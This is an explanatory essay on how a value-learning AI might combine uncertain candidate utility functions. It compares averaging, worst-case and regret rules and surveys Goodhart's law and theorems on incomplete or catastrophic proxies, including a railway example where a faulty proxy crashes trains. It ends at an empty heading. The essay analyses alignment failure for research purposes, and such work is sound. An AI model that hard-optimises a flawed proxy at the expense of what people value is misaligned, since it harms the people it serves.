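# Averaging or worst case: how an AI should combine uncertain human preferences

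## The problem and the rules for combining candidates

In value learning, an AI infers what people want from their statements, choices and corrections, instead of having its designers write the goal down in full. Researchers usually represent the goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. (They tend to call it a reward function when it scores the steps or outputs of a trained system.) The AI learns the function because people are bad at writing it. Nate Soares argued in a technical report that a machine acts as programmed, and that what its makers formally specify can fit poorly with what they intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, announced the report in *New report* (2015).

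An AI that learns in this way usually ends up with several candidate utility functions, each of which might correctly describe what the person wants. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes one such agent, which has a probability distribution over different values and updates it when new information comes in. Daniel Dewey proposed a similar agent in 2011. According to *value learning*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, Dewey's agent has a pool of possible utility functions and weights each by its probability given the agent's interactions so far. The agent eventually has to act, but the candidates rank the available options differently.

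Methods for combining candidates usually start by assuming realizability, which means that the truth is among the candidates considered. Some critics doubt this. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go, and that some of those values may not trade off against each other on any single scale. In that case, no single utility function would represent the person's preferences, so no candidate would be correct.

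### Why more evidence does not settle it

Even with more data, the list of candidates often cannot be narrowed to one. The standard method for inferring a reward function from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the person acts so as to get what they want. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes three obstacles to it. First, a reward function that scores everything the same makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the person did. Second, rescaling a reward function doesn't change any choices. Third, the same behaviour can be optimal under two reward functions that differ in substance. For example, someone who cycles to work every day may be saving money or may enjoy the exercise. Their cycling alone doesn't show which, but whether they keep cycling when offered a free bus pass could.

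Asking people to compare options leaves a similar gap. Two reward functions can produce the same preferences over trajectories (whole courses of events), and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that no amount of preference data can then tell them apart. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generalizes this by treating a source of data as a function f that turns the true reward function R* into observations. The learner sees only f(R*), so data from that source cannot distinguish between reward functions that share the same value of f. One such f is noisy rationality, the standard model in which people choose better options more often, with random error.

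This uncertainty matters only in decisions where the surviving candidates lead to different outcomes, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* also notes. An AI faces more such decisions as it becomes able to affect more of the world.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, illustrates the ambiguity with Ben, who picks a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. Background knowledge helps here, for example that Ben hates anchovies. But a further difficulty survives even if the AI reads every choice correctly, because people never get the chance to show an attitude to most outcomes. De Font-Reaulx would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, and has never had one to run away from. He calls this the value generalization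 problem. An AI that only chooses the next song needs to predict very little, whereas one with powers beyond ours would need to predict attitudes to events that have never happened.

He thinks the problem is solvable. Many of our values serve other values. For example, Miriam wants a vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu, so an AI that knows about the flu and about her beliefs can infer the first desire from the second. The same reasoning applies to scorpions and unprecedented catastrophes. This seems right, but it is a better guide to the direction of a preference than to its size. In his formula, the value of being vaccinated depends on how much worse Miriam finds having the flu than not having it, and someone still has to supply that number. To act, the AI often needs a tradeoff weight, meaning how much of one good a person would give up for a unit of another, and uncertainty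 about that weight tends to persist.

### One person or many

The same mathematics applies when an AI must combine the utility functions of several people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish this problem from alignment with a single principal, the person an AI serves. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* cites Harsanyi's theorem for the case of several principals. If the principals agree about how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, then an agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities follows a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off.

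An agent that averages over candidates computes a weighted sum, as does one that combines the preferences of several people, but the weights mean different things. The weight on a candidate is an estimate of how likely it is to be correct, so evidence can change it. No observation could show that a person was the wrong one to include, because her weight is her share in the decision. An AI that disregards 2% of the people it serves has therefore decided who counts, whereas it only risks a factual error when it disregards a candidate with a 2% probability.

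An argument about uncertainty over one person's preferences may therefore fail for disagreement between people. Leonard Savage, the statistician who did most to establish modern expected utility theory, made this distinction in 1951. Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage* that Savage saw no need for a worst-case rule in individual decisions, since an individual always has some beliefs about the probabilities. For groups, he defended the rule as a compromise that keeps "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion" as small as possible. From here on, the candidates are rival accounts of one person's preferences. Disagreement between people returns in the discussion of trained reward models, which learn from many raters.

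### The rules

The candidates are U₁, U₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The agent does not know which candidate is correct, and it may also not know which outcome an option will lead to. E stands for the expectation over outcomes only.

The averaging rule chooses the option with the highest value of p₁E[U₁] + p₂E[U₂] + …, the probability-weighted average over the candidates. Its classic defence is Savage's 1954 theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under some subjective probability distribution. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir to show that maximising expected return under an uncertain reward function is the same as maximising return under the average reward function. The agent can therefore average the candidates first and optimise the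 resulting function, ignoring its uncertainty at least until new evidence arrives.

The minimum rule takes each option's lowest score under any candidate and chooses the option for which that score is highest. It goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1939 proposed minimising the greatest expected loss when one ignores prior probabilities. According to Giocoli, Wald's later justification was modest. Nature does not set out to harm the experimenter, but nobody knows what Nature has chosen, so it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature were trying to cause harm.

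"Score under its worst candidate" has two readings, and people who argue about the minimum rule do not always say which one they mean.

On one reading, the agent maximises the expectation of the minimum, E[min U]. It sets each outcome's utility to the lowest score that any candidate gives that outcome. This defines a new, more pessimistic utility function, and the agent maximises its expected value in the usual way.

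On the other reading, the agent calculates an option's expected utility under each candidate separately, then scores the option by the lowest of these expectations, min E[U]. No single utility function reproduces this rule, because under expected utility a fair coin flip between two options scores exactly halfway between them, while under min E[U] it can score higher than both.

The expectation of the minimum is never larger than the minimum of the expectations, which in turn is never larger than the average.

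*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives axioms for the minimum of the expectations. Its decision-maker has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and values each option at its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. The theory is about unknown states of nature, and the unknown state can be which candidate is correct. The rule reduces to averaging if the set contains a single distribution, and to the pure minimum of the expectations if it contains every possible distribution over the candidates. Sets in between give intermediate degrees of caution. Another way to get intermediate caution is to use a soft minimum, a smooth function that puts extra weight on low scores.

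Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret under a candidate is the gap between its score and the best score available under that candidate. Savage recast Wald's rule this way in 1951 because he found the version based on raw scores "ultra-pessimistic" and thought nobody had offered a serious justification for it. To illustrate his concern, suppose one option scores 10 under one candidate and 0 under another, while a safe option scores 1 under both. The minimum rule takes the safe option, giving up a possible gain of 9 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Minimax regret, if the agent may randomise, takes the risky option nine times in ten.

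In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2020) compares averaging, maximin (his name for the minimum rule) and minimax regret. He says there is "no clearly best way" to choose among options once the dominated ones are removed. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one.

### Three actions and a coin

Suppose an AI must find a home for someone and has two candidates left for what she prefers. Under L, which has a probability of 50.1%, she cares most about quiet, and under R, which has a probability of 49.9%, she cares most about company. The AI can choose a remote cottage (a), a flat in the city centre (b), or a suburban house that is middling for both quiet and company (c), or it can flip a fair coin between a and b.

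| Option | Score under L | Score under R | Average | Expectation of the minimum | Minimum of the expectations | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (cottage) | 1 | 0 | **0.501** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b (flat) | 0 | 1 | 0.499 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c (suburb) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| coin flip between a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Averaging picks the cottage, by a margin of 0.002 over the flat. The expectation of the minimum picks the suburb, since the coin is certain to deliver a home that one of the candidates scores at zero. The minimum of the expectations picks the coin flip, and so does minimax regret. (The table takes for granted that a 1 under L is worth the same as a 1 under R, and the point about rescaling shows that choice data alone need not justify this.)

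The coin flip wins because it is a hedge. Whatever it loses under L it gains under R, so its average isn't terrible under either candidate. Gilboa and Schmeidler include this idea in their theory as an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which, if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. But if the coin comes up for the flat, the AI faces an option that scores 0 under L, and it will want to flip again if it reapplies the same rule, so it has to commit to the result in advance.

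Picking the suburb has a different drawback. The coin flip has a higher expected score than the suburb under both L and R, so the AI has chosen something worse in expectation whichever candidate is correct. An averaging agent would never pick the suburb, whatever probabilities it gave to L and R, because either the cottage or the flat always averages at least 0.5. The suburb is still defensible if one cares that the home she actually gets is tolerable on every account of her wishes, since a good average over coin flips doesn't guarantee that.

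The advantage of averaging is that it responds to changes in probability. If L's probability rises to 99%, averaging scores the cottage at 0.99, while both readings of the minimum, and minimax regret, give the same answers as before because they don't use the probabilities of L and R. With Gilboa and Schmeidler's intermediate sets, the choice does depend on the probabilities. If the AI can say only that L's probability lies between 45% and 55%, the coin flip still wins, but once the whole range is above 50%, the cottage wins. The choice also depends on how good the compromise is. In the original example, all of these rules would have picked the suburb if it had scored 0.6 under both candidates.

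### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Whichever rule the agent follows, it will almost never optimise the person's true utility function. The average of the candidates and the function built from their minimum are both proxies, utility functions that the agent optimises in place of the true one. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy which tracks what we want stops tracking it when something optimises it hard. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control.

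Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: choosing whatever has the highest proxy score also selects for error in the proxy, so the true value of the winner tends to fall short of its score.
- Extremal: pushing the proxy to extreme values leads into conditions unlike those in which anyone observed its link to the goal, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits.
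- Causal: intervening to raise the proxy changes the relationship itself, as when someone relies on a model of local wind speeds to build so many windmills that they alter the wind.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The variants differ in how much a well-informed agent can do about them. The regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but an agent that knows how noisy its proxy is can allow for it. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, an option with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true value of 2. Extremal effects are harder to allow for, because the correction depends on how the proxy relates to true value in situations nobody has observed. Either rule is vulnerable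 to them if every candidate omits something the person cares about, because an agent can leave that good at zero and still score highly on every candidate.

### The dispute

Defenders of averaging hold that it is the only one of these rules that uses everything the AI knows, including how likely each candidate is and how the person trades one good against another. If there is a reason for caution, they argue, the agent can include it in the average, for instance as a steep penalty on outcomes that might be disastrous, and weigh it against the benefits that caution would give up. Defenders of the minimum reply that those probabilities and tradeoff weights come from people who misjudge both, and that an agent that optimises hard will tend to find the places where the misjudgement is worst. A worst-case rule limits the damage without anyone having to know beforehand which number was wrong, provided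 that a candidate close to the truth is on the list. Defenders of averaging can answer that the AI can treat this misjudgement as another source of uncertainty and correct for it with a bias model, a description of how people's choices and statements depart from what they value. Whether anyone can build a good enough bias model is an open question, and much of the disagreement about the two rules depends on it.

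## Listing the candidates and putting them on one scale

Both rules start from a list of candidates, and neither can correct for something that every candidate leaves out. Suppose none of the candidates for the woman who needs a home includes damp. A dry cottage and an otherwise identical damp one then score the same under every candidate, so they have the same average and the same minimum. A soft minimum or minimax regret would not help, because they also use only the candidates' scores.

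The result is often worse than indifference, because the AI will tend to pick damp cottages even though damp earns no points under any candidate. Damp cottages tend to be cheaper, and the AI can spend the savings on things that do earn points, such as a quieter street.

The list of candidates can cover something the designer forgot. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a simulated robot whose designer forgot about lava because she expected terrain without any. The robot's candidates still included many possible weights on lava, since all of them fitted her instructions equally well. Some of these weights made lava terrible, so a robot that planned for its worst candidate avoided it. This worked only because the candidates could score lava, either directly or through the robot's sensor readings. If the robot had represented terrain by its colour values, probably no candidate would have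 been close to the true reward.

Even if the true function is on the list, an averaging AI may give it little weight. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, points out that a function covering everything a person cares about is likely to be complicated, and that learning methods often penalise complexity. The best candidate can then end up with a lower probability than simpler ones that leave out something crucial. The pure minimum is less affected because it ignores probabilities. If the true function is not on the list (a failure of realizability, and a common objection to Bayesian methods), Armstrong expects some Goodhart effects, perhaps disastrous ones. He thinks this is probably the most important problem in the area.

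### What an omission can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how harmful an omission can be. In its model, a state of the world consists of L attributes, and the person's true utility U rises with each of them. Because resources are limited, a constraint function C also rises with each attribute, and a state is feasible only if C is at most zero. Each attribute has a lower bound. The person gives the AI a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the AI maximizes that proxy.

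Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that rewards only revenue and engagement. Suppose the four attributes start at 2, 2, 6.5 and 6.5, for a total of 17, and that none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can at first rise as high as 20, the maximum possible. But when the proxy reaches its peak, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are zero, and the total has fallen to 14.1.

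The first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. If a missing attribute were still above its bound, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

The theorem covers any continuous proxy that rises with each of its attributes. If every candidate is such a proxy and all of them omit the same attribute, then their average and their minimum are also such proxies. The AI will therefore drive the omitted attribute to its lower bound under either rule.

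Reaching a lower bound need not be terrible. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is, based on a property called compactness. For any utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have utility of at least u is compact if, roughly, going far enough in any direction always leads to a state that violates the constraint or is worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this set is compact for every u if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every u, optimisation eventually takes true utility to u or below, provided that a missing attribute can fall low enough.

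Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, or (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). Suppose U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the cost of another unit of an attribute never falls below some positive amount. Compactness then follows if sensitivity never increases as an attribute grows and approaches zero. Taking resources from a neglected attribute may be worthwhile at first, but it becomes less worthwhile as more is taken.

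They also consider a person who can replace the proxy, or switch the AI off, at regular intervals. If the AI might take any path that raises the proxy, however wasteful, the plan with the best worst case is to switch it off at once, for a gain of zero. They get a better result by assuming that the AI lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only in order to raise one the proxy includes. A proxy of the most sensitive attributes then improves true utility for a while, after which the person has to update it.

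### Proxies that leave nothing out

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. In his example, utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only happiness. Optimisation ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Someone who started with 3 of each is worse off, since the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, but someone who started with 2 of each is slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether the proxy will leave us worse off than we are now. The condition also fails to hold for any utility function with a floor, although proxies can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

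Neth replaces this with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that today's state is better than every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum. Together with the first theorem, this implies that fully optimising the proxy leaves the person worse off than today. The condition assumes much of what it is meant to establish, but people can judge whether it holds, because they only have to ask whether any achievable amount of other goods would make up for losing this one.

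Neth also objects that a proxy need not omit anything. If true utility is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights, someone might use x + y instead. This proxy includes every feature in a simpler form, so the theorems about missing attributes don't apply to it. He agrees that requiring the AI to do well on several proxies at once doesn't help with a feature that none of them measures. He also thinks an updated proxy isn't a complete answer, because choosing the most sensitive attributes requires people to measure the things that were too hard to measure originally.

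Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend the analysis to proxies that cover everything. In their setup, researchers train an AI until its value function g passes some test of closeness to the human value function f, then deploy it. An optimiser with power k turns a starting probability distribution over states into a new one. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. The expected value of g never falls as k grows, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where g is close to its highest value. They call g η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every such optimiser, the expected value of f ends up at η or below as k goes to infinity. They call g catastrophic if this holds when η is the lowest value of f.

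The first version of the model has a finite number of states, N. Both functions score every state from 0 to 1 on a shared scale, and g passes the test if the two functions differ in at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose people value some states more than others but consider none perfect. A catastrophic g can then pass if and only if β is at least 1/N, because that allows the single error of giving the worst state a score of 1.

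If people consider some states perfect and use at least three different scores in all, a catastrophic g must also score every perfect state wrongly, because an optimiser might otherwise choose one of them. With m perfect states, the threshold for β rises to (m + 1)/N.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the first result with a railway junction where two trains are approaching and an AI controls two switches:

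| Final state | Human value | Value under a catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three of the four states, but it crashes the trains. Each extra switch doubles the number of states. With 20 switches there are more than a million, and an AI that agreed with people on 99.9999% of them could still be catastrophic.

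Combining candidates can help here, although it could not help with an omission. Suppose the AI has both columns of the table as candidates. The crash's lowest score is 0, so an AI using the minimum rule sends both trains straight ahead. An AI using the averaging rule does the same unless the faulty candidate has a probability above 90%. But if every candidate gives the crash a 1, as could happen with reward models that share an error, neither rule prevents the crash.

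In the second version, states vary continuously, and the test is looser in that it ignores differences of up to α. The probability that f and g differ by more than α at a state sampled from a given density must be below β. Some catastrophic g passes this test however small α and β are. The main step in the proof is to add a spike to f at its worst state. The spike is so thin that the test will almost never sample it.

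The third version deals with Neth's case. Here f and g both rise with every attribute on a list, but may trade the attributes off differently. Cross and colleagues show that if the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if people value some state on the Pareto frontier at η or less. On the frontier, no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example, a restaurant's AI counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but may still give up satisfaction completely. The AI does end up on the frontier, and the outcome can be the worst possible only if the feasible set has an unusual shape.

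The loss from a wrong tradeoff depends on the shape of the frontier of feasible combinations. Suppose people value two goods at 2a + b and the AI values them at a + 2b. If the limit is a + b ≤ 10, the AI produces 10 units of b and none of a, which gives people 10 out of a possible 20. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 100, it produces about 4.5 of a and 8.9 of b, which gives people 17.9 out of a possible 22.4. Armstrong makes the general point that small errors have small effects when the frontier is rounded but tend to push the outcome to one end when it is flat.

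### The assumption of unlimited optimisation

These theorems all describe what happens in the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the AI eventually raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows, and Cross and colleagues let k go to infinity. Neth notes that the theorems imply nothing about how quickly things go wrong without further assumptions about the path of the optimisation.

When the optimiser's power is limited, the outcome can be much milder. Cross and colleagues describe one optimiser that multiplies each state's probability by e^(kg) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the four states of the junction start out equally likely, the expected human value is 0.50 at k = 0, 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and less than 0.01 at k = 50. In the recommender example, some optimisation was even beneficial. Cross and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit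 optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose from the top few percent of actions instead of always taking the best one.

Their theorems also concern whether a catastrophic proxy exists, and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. They describe the thin spike as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the functions that training produces, which they don't have. So an AI that disagrees with people about very few states may well be safe, but the low rate of disagreement doesn't guarantee it.

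### Units and zero points

The result in the railway example depended heavily on both candidates using a scale from 0 to 1. If the crash had scored 100 under the faulty candidate, an averaging AI would have crashed the trains even if that candidate had a probability of only 1%. Choice data can't rule out such a score, because it doesn't determine a candidate's units.

Armstrong gives an extreme case in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, where the candidates are moral theories. Under one, which he calls exponential utilitarianism, a population's value is its average utility multiplied by two to the power of its size. For ten thousand people, that power of two has more than 3,000 digits. An AI that averaged over moral theories would therefore follow this one, even if it thought the theory almost certainly false.

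The minimum rule also depends on units, and in addition it depends on where each candidate's zero is. Take the cottage and the flat again, with new scores and with L and R now equally likely:

| Scale used for R | Cottage (L, R) | Flat (L, R) | Averages | Averaging picks | Minimums | Minimum rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7, 3 | 4, 5 | 5 and 4.5 | cottage | 3 and 4 | flat |
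| R doubled | 7, 6 | 4, 10 | 6.5 and 7 | flat | 6 and 4 | cottage |
| 3 added to R | 7, 6 | 4, 8 | 6.5 and 6 | cottage | 6 and 4 | cottage |

The woman's preferences under R are the same in all three rows, but doubling R's units reverses the choice under both rules, in opposite directions. Moving R's zero reverses only the minimum rule's choice, because it adds 1.5 to the average of both homes and so doesn't change the difference between them. An AI needs to compare differences in score across candidates to average them, and to take a minimum it also needs to compare levels, for example to know that a 3 under R is really worse than a 4 under L.

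*Inverse Reward Design* shows that the choice of zero can change which action the minimum rule picks. Suppose the AI has two actions, and the designer sets the zero so that the second action scores 0 under every candidate. The rule will then choose the second action unless the first is better under every candidate. If she had set the zero at the first action instead, the first would have had that advantage. The paper concludes that "rewards need a reference point", and it tries three.

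One choice of zero point is the robot's initial state, which makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Another is the average of the features it would have encountered in training, which makes it fall back on familiar behaviour. The last adjusts each candidate for the total reward available under it. The training average worked best in the lava experiments, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. The best choice is likely to vary with the situation. Minimax regret doesn't depend on where each candidate's zero is set, but it still depends on the units.

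### Range or variance

The usual remedy is to normalise the candidates by rescaling each one so that some statistic is the same for all of them. Range normalisation sets the worst option to 0 and the best to 1 under every candidate. Variance normalisation gives the options' scores the same variance under every candidate. Variance normalisation fixes only the units, so the minimum rule would still need a common zero point.

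The two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose there are three homes, that L has a probability of 52% and R of 48%, and that the AI averages:

| Home | Score under L | Score under R |
|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 1 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 |
| Suburban house | 0 | 0.5 |

The range is already 1 under both candidates, so with range normalisation the AI picks the cottage, by 0.52 to 0.48. R has the smaller variance, because the suburban house sits in the middle of R's scale. Variance normalisation therefore stretches R more than L, and the flat wins by 1.18 to 1.10. If a second, identical flat comes on the market, both variances change and the cottage wins by 1.20 to 1.16. The number of identical flats shouldn't affect the choice between a cottage and a flat, and it has no effect under range normalisation.

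A different weakness of range normalisation is that it depends entirely on the two most extreme options. Adding a condemned building that nobody would choose to the original three homes, with a score of 0 under L and −4 under R, increases the range under R to 5. The difference under R between the cottage and the flat then shrinks to a fifth of what it was, so the AI will pick the cottage unless R has a probability above 83%. Variance normalisation does hardly any better with so few options (the threshold is 82%), though a single bad option would affect it less in a longer list.

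Armstrong, who worked on these methods with Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, reports that range normalisation has the best formal properties. It ignores duplicates, and it isn't affected when the AI distinguishes between possible worlds that differ only in a detail irrelevant to every candidate, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer variance normalisation instead. They want each moral theory to have an equal say, and they formalise this idea in two ways. Variance normalisation follows from reasonable axioms under both formalisations, while range normalisation does so under only one.

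They also argue against normalising separately for each decision, because any of these methods can then lead someone to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. They would rather normalise once across all the decisions the agent might face, weighting each by how likely the agent is to face it. This would also make it harder for a single duplicate flat or condemned building to change the result.

Giving every candidate equal influence makes more sense for rival moral theories than for rival accounts of one person's preferences. If she hardly minds where she lives under one account, that account ought to have little influence on the choice of a home, and normalising would give it too much. A better unit would be something that is worth the same to her under every account. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a dollar. He later noticed a problem with using it for moral theories, since a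 dollar may be worth more under a theory that has less money to spend, which would reduce that theory's influence further. He still thought it sensible for value learning, but even there it fails for any candidate under which money hardly matters.

### Diminishing returns

Normalising rescales a candidate but doesn't change its shape, and the shape often matters more. Armstrong's example is a robot that can move between a left square and a right one. One candidate gives 1 for each turn the robot spends in the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn in the right square. If the first candidate has a probability of 50.1%, an averaging robot goes left and stays there forever.

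Armstrong then has the robot discount future rewards and changes the candidates slightly, so that after n turns in a square, the next turn there earns only 1/(log n + 1). These returns diminish very slowly, yet the robot now keeps going back to both squares for any two nonzero probabilities. Armstrong thinks that much of our fear of Goodhart's law comes from knowing that our values have diminishing returns while the reward functions we work with are linear. For example, we would not trade an ideal world for one with twice as much friendship and no fun.

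An averaging AI can't supply this curvature itself, because the average of linear functions is linear. Suppose it has 10 units of effort to divide between quiet (x) and company (y), and it assigns a probability of 51% to the candidate x and 49% to the candidate y. It will spend all 10 units on quiet. If the candidates are √x and √y instead, it will spend 5.2 on quiet and 4.8 on company.

The minimum rule would split the effort equally even with the linear candidates, and part of its appeal is that it has the same effect as diminishing returns in cases like this. But the split depends on the units. Writing the second candidate as 2y changes nothing about the woman, yet the minimum rule then gives 6.7 to quiet and 3.3 to company.

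Writing diminishing returns into the candidates is therefore safer, whichever rule the AI follows. How quickly the returns should diminish is harder to determine. A person's everyday choices mostly show how much she values a little more or less of something than she already has. For amounts she has never experienced, the AI will usually have to rely on what she says they would be worth to her.

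## Getting tradeoffs from people, and how people get them wrong

Her answers will depend partly on how the AI asks. Decision analysts, who advise on choices between competing goals, usually write the value of an option a as a weighted sum, v(a) = k₁v₁(a) + k₂v₂(a) + …. Each vᵢ scores the option on one attribute, often from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best, and each kᵢ is that attribute's weight. The tradeoff weight between two attributes follows from their k's and the ranges the scores cover.

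Suppose someone compares jobs by yearly pay and by the length of the commute. There are four common ways to learn how she trades one against the other:

- Direct rating: she divides 100 points between pay and commute according to how important each is to her.
- Swing weighting: she imagines a job that is the worst on offer in both respects and says which of the two she would rather raise to its best level. That swing gets 100 points, and she rates the other swing against it.
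- Pricing: she says how much pay she would give up for a commute that is, say, ten minutes shorter. In a close relative called matching, she fills in the salary that would make two jobs equally good.
- Pairwise choice: she picks between two complete jobs, and someone else works out the weights. If she prefers 32,000 euros with a 20-minute commute to 36,000 euros with a 50-minute one, a minute is worth more than 133 euros a year to her. One choice gives only a bound, so this method needs many choices.

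von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding had 200 people weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites by four methods of this kind, in order to compare how consistent the answers were within each method and between methods. If people had fixed tradeoff weights and could report them, the method would make no difference. Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that it can make a large one.

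### Prices and choices disagree

The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), which paired bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, which involved no real money, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

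The students chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

Carelessness doesn't explain these reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each person has one true preference and sometimes misreports it at random. The best-fitting version implied that students would choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher as often as they did the opposite. They actually did the first in 42.5% of cases and the opposite in 3.1%.

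Money and practice did not remove the effect either. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real winnings, faced every decision three times and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Six of them still reversed whenever they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so some of the time. In one interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, the student had chosen the safe bet all three times but had asked for 500, 650 and 550 points for the long shot and only 400 points each time for the safe bet.

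Their explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but its relative size was almost unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). People in that experiment gave buying prices, which tend to be lower than selling prices, and reversed their preferences less often.

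The experimenters also tried to talk people out of their answers. Of the eleven students they interviewed, six changed a response after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after seeing how someone could exploit them. That person could sell them the long shot at their own price, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, buy the safe bet back for less, and start again. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

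Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reported a replication in Las Vegas, and David Grether and Charles Plott brought preference reversals to other economists' attention in 1979. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not conclude that people are irrational. Rough methods save effort, and they may work well enough when nobody has set out to exploit them. Their errors may matter more when an AI optimises hard against someone's stated prices.

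A similar gap appears without any gambling. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) compared choice with matching, in which people fill in a missing figure to make two options equally good. In one problem, a road safety programme would hold deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, while another would hold them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of people chose the first. When others did the matching task, nearly all their answers implied a preference for the cheaper programme. This is called the prominence effect. When people choose, they favour the option that is better on the attribute that matters most to them, and they give the other attributes more weight when they have to produce a number.

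*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the finding to other kinds of judgement. People's judgements of how strongly they preferred one option resembled their choices, their judgements of what each option was worth in money resembled their matching answers, and their ratings fell in between. Developers usually train reward models on choices, so those models may lean towards whatever the raters consider most important. It is unclear whether that is a distortion, because these experiments don't establish that the matching answers are correct.

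### Amounts and ranges

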